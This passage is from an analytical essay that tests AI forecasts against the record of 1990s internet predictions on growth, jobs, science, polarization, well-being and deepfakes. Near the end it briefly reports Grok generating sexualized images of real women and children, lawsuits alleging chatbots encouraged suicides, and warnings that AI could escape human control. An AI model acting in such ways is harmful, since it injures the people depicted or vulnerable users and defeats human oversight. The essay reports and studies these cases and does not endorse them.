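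Another economist, David Henderson, had argued the other side in the same magazine nine months earlier, as he recalls for Econlib (2014). He thought the gains from computers were obvious in cash machines and in offices that needed fewer typists, and that if the government's data didn't show them, something was wrong with the data. He was right about the boom, but his argument would have been just as persuasive if the data had been correct and the gains small.

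Whether Krugman's forecast about internet users was right depends on how its wording is interpreted. He predicted that growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. Growth did slow drastically in percentage terms, from about 58 percent a year between 1995 and 2000 to about 20 percent a year between 2000 and 2005. But the slower growth still added 600 million people, and they communicated with each other a great deal.

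BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* (2021) calls Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine "completely defensible", because productivity grew more slowly in the age of the internet than before. When Krugman wrote, another economist, Rudi Dornbusch, was forecasting an endless boom, and Krugman looks fairly sensible by comparison. However, nobody has measured what the fax machine did for the economy, so his claim can't be tested. Slow growth also doesn't show that the internet contributed nothing, since growth might have been even slower without it. And official statistics leave out most of what people gain from free services.

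### How much growth to expect from AI

Andreessen, Altman and Amodei all make large claims about growth. In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen writes that AI may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time, with record growth in jobs and wages, but he gives no figure or date. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman expects the world to get richer very quickly while whole classes of jobs disappear. Amodei, the most specific of the three, suggests in "The Adolescence of Technology" that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. An economy would double in about seven years at 10 percent and in less than four at 20 percent. His "Machines of Loving Grace" describes growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world as a dream scenario.

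Most economists who have made estimates expect far less. The table shows how much larger an economy with AI would be after ten years than one growing at 2 percent a year without it.

| Forecast | What it claims | Output after ten years, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.66% more productivity in total over ten years | 1.01 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68 points a year of extra growth, as a median | 1.07 |
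| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points a year of extra productivity growth | 1.16 |
| Amodei (2026) | Growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible | 2.1 to 5.1 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | Growth of 30% a year is plausible if AI can replace most human labor | 11 |

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, reached his estimate by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. He used research suggesting that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives his estimate of about 0.66 percent.

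His inputs describe the AI of 2023, which could do much less than today's. Better AI could raise his estimate, but even if companies used it for all of the 20 percent, with the same savings, the total would be 2.9 percent after ten years, still tiny compared with what Amodei suggests. Acemoglu and Amodei disagree mainly about what AI is. Acemoglu treats it as a tool that makes some existing work cheaper. Amodei expects something like a large new population of skilled workers and scientists, who would invent things as well as do the tasks on the list.

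Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study AI's future progress, explain how AI could make growth explosive. A country can't quickly produce more workers, but if AI can do a worker's job, a company can add labor by buying chips. The extra output pays for more chips, which produce more output and more research. The main objection is that the process can go no faster than the steps AI can't do. If people still have to build the power stations or approve the medicines, AI will produce ideas faster than people can act on them.

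### Productivity, software and hiring by late 2026

American productivity has improved, but the pattern doesn't clearly point to AI. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 0.6 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, which only returns growth to its average since 1947. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase for the year to the third quarter of 2026, so growth was close to average while AI was spreading fast. For businesses including farms, growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025, whereas we would expect it to have sped up if AI were the main cause.

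There is no sign yet of the boom Andreessen expects. It's too early to reject the Goldman Sachs forecast because it covers the ten years after businesses adopt AI widely, and The Productivity Institute described adoption as limited but rising in its review of late 2025. Acemoglu's forecast may be impossible to check because it amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made a larger revision than that to its estimate for a single quarter of 2026, from 0.3 to 0.8 percent at an annual rate.

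AI has changed work most in software, so gains should appear there among the first. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?", September 2026).

A gap of that size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a software release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 percent of the time it took before, so a team can make 30 percent more releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56 percent more. Coding's share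 will vary from company to company, but any business with slow steps that AI doesn't speed up will face a similar limit.

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. "1m+ missing jobs" (Axios, November 2026) reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and an organization called RAISE US. According to the study, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have stopped hiring, mostly without laying people off, and this hurts people at the start of their careers most.

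The study names AI as a possible cause of the decline. AI is very unlikely to have started it, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganized their work around it. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. AI could still be prolonging a decline that began for other reasons.

Either way, these figures don't fit Andreessen's forecast of record job growth very well, at least for office workers. Amodei warned in May 2025, and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The figures are nowhere near that either, but his forecast runs until 2030. Altman's more moderate forecast in "The Intelligence Age", that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think, looks about right so far.

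### Proofs, storms and medicines

Some forecasts of scientific progress have already come true. Altman forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. He gave no test of novelty, but results in mathematics make the forecast easy to judge. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026). In November, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

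Mathematics is close to the ideal case for AI because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or permission, and a computer can do much of the checking. The Xena Project reported in "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) that about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof. OpenAI found a sign error that affected three of the manuscripts and withdrew them the next day, whereas a mistake in a drug trial can take years to find. But most new theorems do little for anyone outside mathematics at first, so they count as scientific progress long before they benefit society.

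Weather forecasting comes nearly as close to the ideal, and people benefit from it directly. "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Developers can train such a model on decades of recorded weather and check its forecasts against each new storm within days. The US National Hurricane Center could adopt it without reorganizing much, because its forecasters already compared the output of several models. An extra day's warning saves lives only if officials order an evacuation and people have somewhere to go, but arrangements for both mostly existed before AI.

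New medicines take much longer. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 includes the prevention or cure of nearly all infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. The best evidence so far concerns a few drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial was too small and short to show that the drug keeps people alive, though its results can justify a larger one.

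Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. Chemists found it with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, began late-stage trials in 2023 and reported in December 2025 that they had met their main goals. Better software could have found the molecule sooner, but it wouldn't have shortened the months doctors spent monitoring patients' skin during the trials.

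Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them before the first human trial. If AI cuts those four years to one, the total falls only to nine. Amodei recognizes this limit, but he makes a good argument that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators can also move fast when they want to, as they did in authorizing the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery.

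This answer works better for some of his claims than for others. A strong treatment for an aggressive cancer could show its value within months. Detecting a rare side effect still takes many patients, however well the drug works. Directly testing a treatment meant to let people live to 150 would take many decades, so doctors would have to rely on an earlier sign, such as a blood test, and find out much later whether that sign was reliable.

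### Whether AI can shorten the lag

The history of electric motors may make AI's progress look slower than it will be, because AI, unlike a motor, can do part of the reorganizing itself. It can write the software that connects a new system to an old one, draft the new procedures and train the staff. It can also help replace old software that people are afraid to replace, which is one of the main reasons large organizations change slowly. In 2026 GitHub rebuilt the program behind its coding agent, more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two ("The Codebase Rewrite is Back", Engineer's Codex, November 2026).

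AI also requires customers to buy less new equipment. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and then pay for motors and buildings, but an office with computers and an internet connection can start using a chatbot the same day. The gains took about forty years to appear in the statistics for electricity and 24 for the microprocessor. If that lag roughly halved again, the gains from AI would appear in the mid-2030s, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This is a guess, since two cases are too few to establish a trend, but it is specific enough to check later.

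Other parts of reorganization are slow for reasons mostly unrelated to the amount of work. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to settle who is liable for a missed tumor. A manager may resist a plan that abolishes her department, no matter how quickly AI wrote it. Factory owners in the 1920s had to give their workers different contracts, and companies today will have to negotiate new contracts with workers who have good reason to worry about their future.

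Software companies will probably be the first to find out how much of this work AI can speed up. They can already use AI for some testing and reviewing as well as coding, which would raise the 56 percent limit in the example. But downloads have not kept up with the increase in coding so far, and faster testing won't increase demand for apps.

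## The pessimistic forecasts: dismissal, isolation and polarization

Like Krugman, other pessimists of the 1990s expected too little of the internet, predicting that it would disappoint its users or break down under the load. Others expected it to succeed but feared it would cause social harm, for example by leaving its users lonely or sorting them into hostile camps. The dismissals are famous for being wrong, but the warnings of social harm have held up better, and researchers still debate several of them.

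### Stoll and Metcalfe

In February 1995, *Newsweek* published an article by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades and had caught at least one hacker. In the article, which The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints, he wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and that no computer network would change the way government works. He responded "Uh, sure" to Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

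Most of Clifford Stoll's evidence was good at the time. He spent 15 minutes looking online for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a biography written by an eighth-grader, a broken game and a picture of a London monument. His local mall did more business in an afternoon than the internet did in a month. There was no trustworthy way to send money online, and nobody wanted to read a book on a laptop at the beach. When a candidate in affluent Westchester County, New York, put all his press releases on an online bulletin board, fewer than 30 voters logged in.

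Stoll mistook these problems for permanent features of networks, but somebody could get rich by solving many of them. Brin and Page described one solution, Google, three years later. Few Westchester voters logged in partly because few people anywhere were online. In remarks collected by Elon University, Stoll also told *Computerworld* that managers wouldn't connect everyone's desktop computer to the internet. He expected clerks to waste time browsing and outsiders to break in. Both happened, but companies connected their computers anyway because they gained more than they lost.

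His book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, came out that spring. In it he said he found it easier to fax a note or post a letter than to send an email. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) points out that Stoll had little to say about the World Wide Web, which was becoming popular as the book appeared.

His predictions about people were more accurate. He compared online discussion to citizens band radio, "complete with handles, harassment, and anonymous threats," a description that fits the replies to politicians' posts today. He thought that children would remember great teachers and forget educational software. According to Elon University, he also doubted that working from home would replace offices, because working alone isolates people and makes them less loyal, and that prediction looked right for 25 years.

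Retellings have also made Stoll's forecast look worse than it was. In Boing Boing (2010), a writer jokingly summarized his argument as saying that hardware and software would "all top out in the mid-90s". The Hustle later printed the joke as a quotation from Stoll and told readers he had predicted that the internet would die after 1996. He had written neither. The original headline said only that cyberspace "isn't, and will never be, nirvana", which is hard to dispute. Readers did the reverse of retrofitting here, changing an old forecast to make it more wrong. "Wrong? Yep," Stoll wrote, explaining that he had been trying to answer people who thought the internet would solve our problems.

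Robert Metcalfe made a much more testable forecast. In December 1995, he predicted in *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University. One of his 11 reasons, also in Elon University's collection, was that the network was already overloaded at times and that flat monthly fees couldn't pay for more capacity. This was a sensible worry, since a customer on a flat fee who downloads more costs more to serve but pays no more. But Metcalfe assumed that capacity would barely grow as demand rose. Instead, equipment got cheaper, and investors put so much money into new cables that many of the companies laying them later went bankrupt.

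Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he told network engineers that he had done so with a spoon, in front of about 1,000 people. He conceded because 1996 had passed without a "gigalapse", his word for a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the largest outage that year, at America Online in August, users lost 118 million hours.

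A billion lost hours was a very high threshold. The ITU counted 40 million users in 1995, so each would have had to lose 25 hours, which means the entire internet would have had to be down for more than a day. The threshold is much easier to reach now. Facebook and its sister services had roughly 3 billion users when they failed for about six hours in October 2021, which makes 18 billion lost hours if we count every user for the whole outage. The internet didn't collapse then either. Scott Bradner had explained why in *Was Bob a year too early?* (Network World, 1997). The internet is a collection of networks, so one of them can have serious problems without bringing down the rest.

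Metcalfe said that he stood by his story and that "we were lucky", which sounds like Leyden's defense of *The Long Boom*. But unlike nearly all of the optimists, he had given a date, said what would count as failure, and publicly accepted the penalty for being wrong.

### Whether the internet isolates people

Stoll also wrote that computers and networks "isolate us from one another." Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University soon produced evidence for this. They gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, recorded how much each person used the internet, and surveyed them before and after. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households during their first one or two years online. People who spent more time online talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut and colleagues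 called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate, which is usually good for them.

Three years later, in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) followed 208 members of the original families and found that most of the negative effects had disappeared, with only the rise in stress lasting. Depressive symptoms had increased with internet use in the first period and decreased with it in the second. The journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, came out in 2002.

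One explanation is that few of the families' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so using the internet usually took time away from them. By 1998 many more were online. Another is that the families had had time to learn what the internet was good for. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the first result could have been accurate and still a bad basis for a forecast. Anyone who used it to predict lasting loneliness was treating a temporary condition as permanent, as Stoll had done with slow searches.

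Kiesler and colleagues also tried to run an experiment. They recruited 446 people from households that had just bought a computer or a television, then offered a random half of the computer buyers free internet service and gave the other half money. Within six months, 84 percent of the households that got money had gone online anyway, compared with 94 percent of those offered free service. Because the groups differed so little, the researchers had to abandon the experiment and compare heavy users with light ones.

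This time, the heavier users' social circles grew, they saw more of their friends and family in person, and they became more trusting, though also slightly more stressed. Outgoing people who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. The internet seems to have most helped people who already had friends, although some had hoped it would compensate those who found it hard to make them.

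In February 2000 Norman Nie, a Stanford political scientist, warned that the internet "could be the ultimate isolating technology". He and Lutz Erbring of the Free University of Berlin had surveyed 4,113 adults, according to Stanford University's *Study offers early look at how Internet is changing daily life* (2000). About a quarter of the people who used the internet for at least five hours a week said they spent less time with family and friends, in person or on the phone. These users made up 36 percent of everyone with internet access, so perhaps one user in eleven reported this change, plus any lighter users who did too. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected, in a piece collected by the University of Vermont, that Nie and Erbring's summary for the press conflicted with their own findings.

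Nie expected the share of heavy users to grow, and it did. The US Surgeon General reported in 2023 that the time Americans spent with friends in person had fallen from about an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic accounts for some of that fall, and nobody has shown how much of the rest is due to the internet. Nie's forecast hasn't failed as Metcalfe's did. But a quarter of users telling him in 2000 that they saw less of their friends was weak evidence for it.

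### Cyberbalkans and the Daily Me

The optimists expected a global village. In *Electronic Communities*, a paper first presented in 1996, the MIT economists Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) asked under what conditions the internet would produce the opposite. They argued that nobody can read or talk to everyone, and calculated that it would take more than five years to read the pages that one search engine added in a month. People therefore have to choose what to read and whom to talk to. If distance no longer limits them, they can choose by interest, politics or ethnic group.

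Suppose a region has four bakers, four brewers and four butchers. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson treat each person's knowledge as an arrow with one coordinate for each topic, and measure how alike two people are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the two know about the same topics in the same proportions and 0 if they share no topics. When people talk to neighbors of different trades, the average over all pairs in the paper's example is 0.77. When everyone can reach everyone and each person prefers their own trade, a baker talks only to bakers. The baker's knowledge then matches that of the other three bakers perfectly and that of the other eight people not at all, so the average falls to 3 ÷ 11, or about 0.27.

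Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson wrote that more connection need not divide people, and that the same mechanism would bring them together if they preferred variety. They stated this condition in advance, which makes their forecast one of the most careful of the period about social effects. It is also hard to test, because few people want only variety or only company like their own.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was more worried. In *Republic.com*, Sunstein (2001) discussed Negroponte's "Daily Me", a newspaper that contains only what its reader has asked for, which Negroponte had offered as a convenience. Sunstein thought democracy needs people to have some experiences in common and to come across subjects and opinions they didn't choose, as they do when they turn the pages of a city newspaper.

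He also drew on experiments showing that when like-minded people discuss a question, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, gave two reasons. A group that leans one way will produce more arguments on that side, and its members will hear few on the other. People also want the group to think well of them, so they adjust their views toward the ones that seem popular. If the internet makes it easy to find such groups, we should expect more of this polarization. Sunstein conceded that the internet was in many ways a great boon for democracy.

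American politics did become more polarized, but Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, found serious reason to doubt that Sunstein's forecast was fully right. They combined nine measures of polarization from a long-running election survey, including how coldly people feel toward the other party and how often they vote for the same party in every race. They then compared age groups. In 2012, 80 percent of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those aged 75 and over.

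If the internet were the main cause, polarization should have grown fastest among the young. Between 1996 and 2012, the polarization index rose by 0.05 points for adults under 40 and by 0.38 points for those aged 75 and over. Eight of the nine measures rose more for the older group. When the researchers extended the comparison to 2016, the groups least likely to use the internet had still changed more, according to Brown University (2017).

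Boxell and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the argument. The internet could have made young people more partisan, and they could then have affected their grandparents by changing which politicians won or what television showed. Something else, such as cable news, could also have polarized the old while the internet polarized the young. But both explanations require a further assumption. The same researchers later found that over four decades, hostility between parties had risen faster in the United States than in eleven other rich countries, which also have the internet. In several of those countries, including Germany and Sweden, hostility had fallen.

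But in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, even the studies designed to establish causes mostly linked digital media to greater polarization. Experiments in which people leave social media have had mixed results. In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the policy views of those who left became less polarized. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger version before the presidential election, and polarization barely changed, PsyPost reported.

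Sunstein may also have been right that the internet would increase polarization but wrong about how. He feared that people would stop hearing from the other side. Some of the studies that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed link polarization to seeing opposing views on social media, which is almost the reverse of a Daily Me. In one experiment, people who saw posts from political opponents on Twitter became more polarized, while in another, people who saw news from opposing outlets on Facebook came to dislike the other party less. The effect may depend on whether people see the other side's newspapers or its angriest users. Experiments on feed ranking have also had mixed results. The internet probably contributes to polarization, but the case that it was the main cause of polarization in America is weak.

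### Well-being and the trouble with averages

Since about 2010, concern has moved from politics to young people's mental health. Facebook's early history provides an unusually good test because the site opened to one college after another between 2004 and 2006. Researchers could therefore compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health, and that more students said poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with their friends.

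Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports a 9 percent increase in depression and a 12 percent increase in generalized anxiety disorder. Tel Aviv University, where one of the researchers works, announced figures of 7 and 20 percent for the same study, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than either set of percentages.

The largest experiment on quitting found a much smaller effect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 2020 experiment, which included about 35,000 Americans. A random 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the others could earn $25 by staying off for one. Afterward, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state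 by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

These results are more compatible than they seem. When Facebook reached a college, nearly everyone joined, so even students who stayed off it lived among people who used it. Someone who quit alone in 2020 changed very little about her social environment. The people who left Instagram also spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with TikTok and YouTube more than with life offline. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study.

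Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while leaving calls, texts and computers alone. Mental health, well-being and attention all improved, by much more than in the Meta experiment, though many participants didn't keep the block on for the whole time. But Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester (2026), who followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years, found no sign that heavier use of social media led to more anxiety or depression a year later. They didn't assign anyone to use it more or less, so their evidence on cause is weaker than an experiment's.

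A small average effect can describe very different situations. In each of the table's three imaginary populations, quitting an app improves mood by an average of 0.04 standard deviations.

| Population | Who changes, and by how much | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone gains 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | One person in ten gains 0.4, and the rest don't change | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| C | One in five gains 0.5, one in five loses 0.3, and the rest don't change | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 |

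In population A, nobody would notice the difference. In B, quitting helps a tenth of users more than therapy usually does. Psychological treatments improve well-being by 0.27 on average, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. In C, banning the app would hurt a fifth of its users. We can't tell from the average alone which population we are in.

Allcott and colleagues looked for groups that responded differently. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. Critics of Instagram would have predicted this, but the researchers hadn't specified the comparison in advance, and if one divides a sample in enough ways, some group will stand out by chance. Leaving Facebook had larger effects on people over 35. Kraut's introverts and extraverts were rather like population C.

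Even a uniform effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose that mood follows a bell curve and that the worst-off 10 percent of 200 million adults count as depressed. If social media lowers everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, the depressed share rises to about 11.1 percent, which is more than 2 million extra people. None of them could tell that social media was responsible. Social media could therefore do most users little harm and still do a great deal of harm in total.

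### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Pessimists about AI have also made some forecasts whose dates have passed, and several repeated Stoll's mistake. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could explain this within about a year.

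The best-known warning of social harm concerned elections. More people were due to vote in 2024 than in any previous year, and AI could now fake a politician's voice or face cheaply. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and emphasized AI's role. That month, New Hampshire voters got calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

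Several groups later counted cases of political AI content. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in *Wired*'s collection and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, for example by editing a real video. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, found 16 fakes that had spread widely during Britain's election and 11 during the European and French elections, but no evidence that any had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation on politics and social topics that its fact-checkers identified, though the company had an interest in reporting a low figure.

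As far as anyone can tell, deepfakes did not swing the elections of 2024. But researchers can only count the fakes that somebody noticed, and private messages are hard to search. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing vote-rigging spread two days before an election that he narrowly lost. Nobody has been able to show whether the recording affected the result. Many people had warned only that deepfakes "could" decide an election, which could not be proved wrong, and it would be unfair to let them count Slovakia as a success and ignore everywhere else.

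Making fakes was never very hard, though the forecasters had assumed it was the hard part of deceiving voters. A liar also has to reach people who don't already agree with him and persuade them, and fakes that are easy to make don't help much with either. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, but it acted on reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign in which deepfakes were not the main issue.

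Treating the results of 2024 as permanent would be just as mistaken. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and in Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. The chatbots mostly used factual claims and evidence, some of them inaccurate. Campaigns seldom get a willing listener for several minutes, as these chatbots did, but many people now talk to a chatbot every day.

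Meanwhile, faked images did great harm outside politics. In January 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Some people had been warning about this use of deepfakes since 2017, but it got far less attention than their use in elections.

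### Companion chatbots

Many people fear that chatbots will damage friendships, as Nie thought the internet would. So far the trials don't show this for the average user. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that this happened each day over a week. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social lives.

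Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial in 2025, with 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to talk. Those who talked most were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end. Newspapers reported this as evidence of harm, but the trial had the same weakness as the first Pittsburgh study. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and no group went without a chatbot for comparison.

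None of these trials could have detected the worst harms. Parents in the United States have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, saying that chatbots encouraged or helped their children to kill themselves. If a chatbot contributed to a suicidal crisis in one user in 10,000, researchers would expect about 0.1 cases in a trial of 981 people, and they usually exclude people in crisis anyway. But one in 10,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would be 80,000 people. OpenAI estimated then that 0.15 percent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To learn whether it harms such users more often than it helps them, researchers would need the company's records and a very large comparison group.

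### Whether AI weakens thinking

The argument between Carr and Cascio about whether Google makes us stupid has started again over chatbots, this time with better evidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey either an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or only their books for mathematics practice. Many students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answers. They did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students with only books, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without the chatbot.

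Students with the hinting version did 127 percent better than the book group in practice sessions and about the same on the exam. The hinting version removed most of the harm, but its results were modest compared with Andreessen's hopes for an AI tutor. In a much more successful trial with 194 Harvard physics students, those who used a carefully designed AI tutor at home learned about twice as much as they did in a well-taught class, and in less time.

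Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in work for Anthropic, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use AI finished only slightly faster and scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand. People who asked the AI to explain things did better on the quiz than people who had it write the code. A much-reported 2025 study from MIT's Media Lab found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but only 18 of its 54 participants came back for the last session.

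The pessimists are therefore right that people who let AI do a task learn less about it. But the Harvard result contradicts the strong determinist claim that AI always reduces learning. These trials can't show whether years of using AI make people worse at thinking in general, because none lasted longer than a few months. The Pittsburgh findings are a reason not to extrapolate from them in either direction.

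### Forecasts of catastrophe

It is too early to judge the gravest forecasts about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that AI systems might escape human control, that terrorists could use them to make biological weapons, and that a government could use them to seize lasting power. His warning about entry-level jobs is also unresolved. In May 2023, he, Altman and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no date or probability.

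The internet record neither confirms nor refutes these forecasts of AI catastrophe. The closest parallel in it is the collapse Metcalfe predicted, and he meant an outage that engineers could repair. Stoll's errors show that people can underrate a technology, and the Pittsburgh studies show that an early harm can fade, but we can't infer from either how likely a very capable AI is to turn against the people who built it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, because most of the people who fear one expect it from systems more capable than today's. Even someone who had put the chance of disaster by 2026 at 5 percent would have expected none by then. If the worst forecast came true, nobody would be alive to evaluate it, so we have to judge it by the arguments and by tests of the systems themselves.

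## Whether the internet's record applies to AI

The internet's history tells us little about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it may tell us more about AI's promised benefits. The case for applying it rests on three premises:

1. The errors people made about the internet were systematic, and not just bad luck.
2. The errors came from how people forecast and who pays them to do it, and not from anything peculiar to the internet.
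3. People forecast AI's effects under similar conditions.

If all three are true, we should discount forecasts of AI's benefits in the areas where internet forecasts failed. Discounting a forecast means believing it less than its author does, not expecting the opposite. For example, someone can discount Andreessen's forecast of an AI tutor for every child without expecting children to learn less.

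### Whether the errors were more than bad luck

A list of failed forecasts can make optimism look like a mistake even when it isn't. Suppose 100 people publish forecasts, 80 of them hopeful and 20 gloomy, and 40 percent of each group are wrong. The list of failures will contain 32 hopeful forecasts and 8 gloomy ones, although the gloomy forecasters did no better. The record of the 1990s also contains more hopeful forecasts than gloomy ones. Book and Frontani deliberately looked in the most visible places, mainly *Wired*, the *New York Times* and Negroponte's book. Janna Anderson (2005), in *Imagining the Internet*, says that most people who spoke publicly about the new networks favored them.

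Many hopeful forecasts also came true. Gates was right that online prices would be lower, and Chris Anderson was right that people wanted more than the shops stocked. The failures also aren't independent. There has been only one internet and one history since 1995, so a single unlucky event could have spoiled many forecasts. If China had had different leaders, for example, Clinton's and Barlow's forecasts might both have proved more accurate.

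The best reason to think the forecasts failed through more than bad luck is that other people saw the mistakes at the time, using ordinary evidence. Michael Schrage looked at how broadcasting had earned its money, Richard Layard at what the telephone had done to cities, and Kalathil and Boas at what dictators were already doing online. Such critics are easy to pick out in hindsight, but their reasons were good whatever happened later. We can conclude that many people made a few bad inferences, such as from cheap publishing to political freedom and from lower costs to equal shares, but not that optimists are usually wrong.

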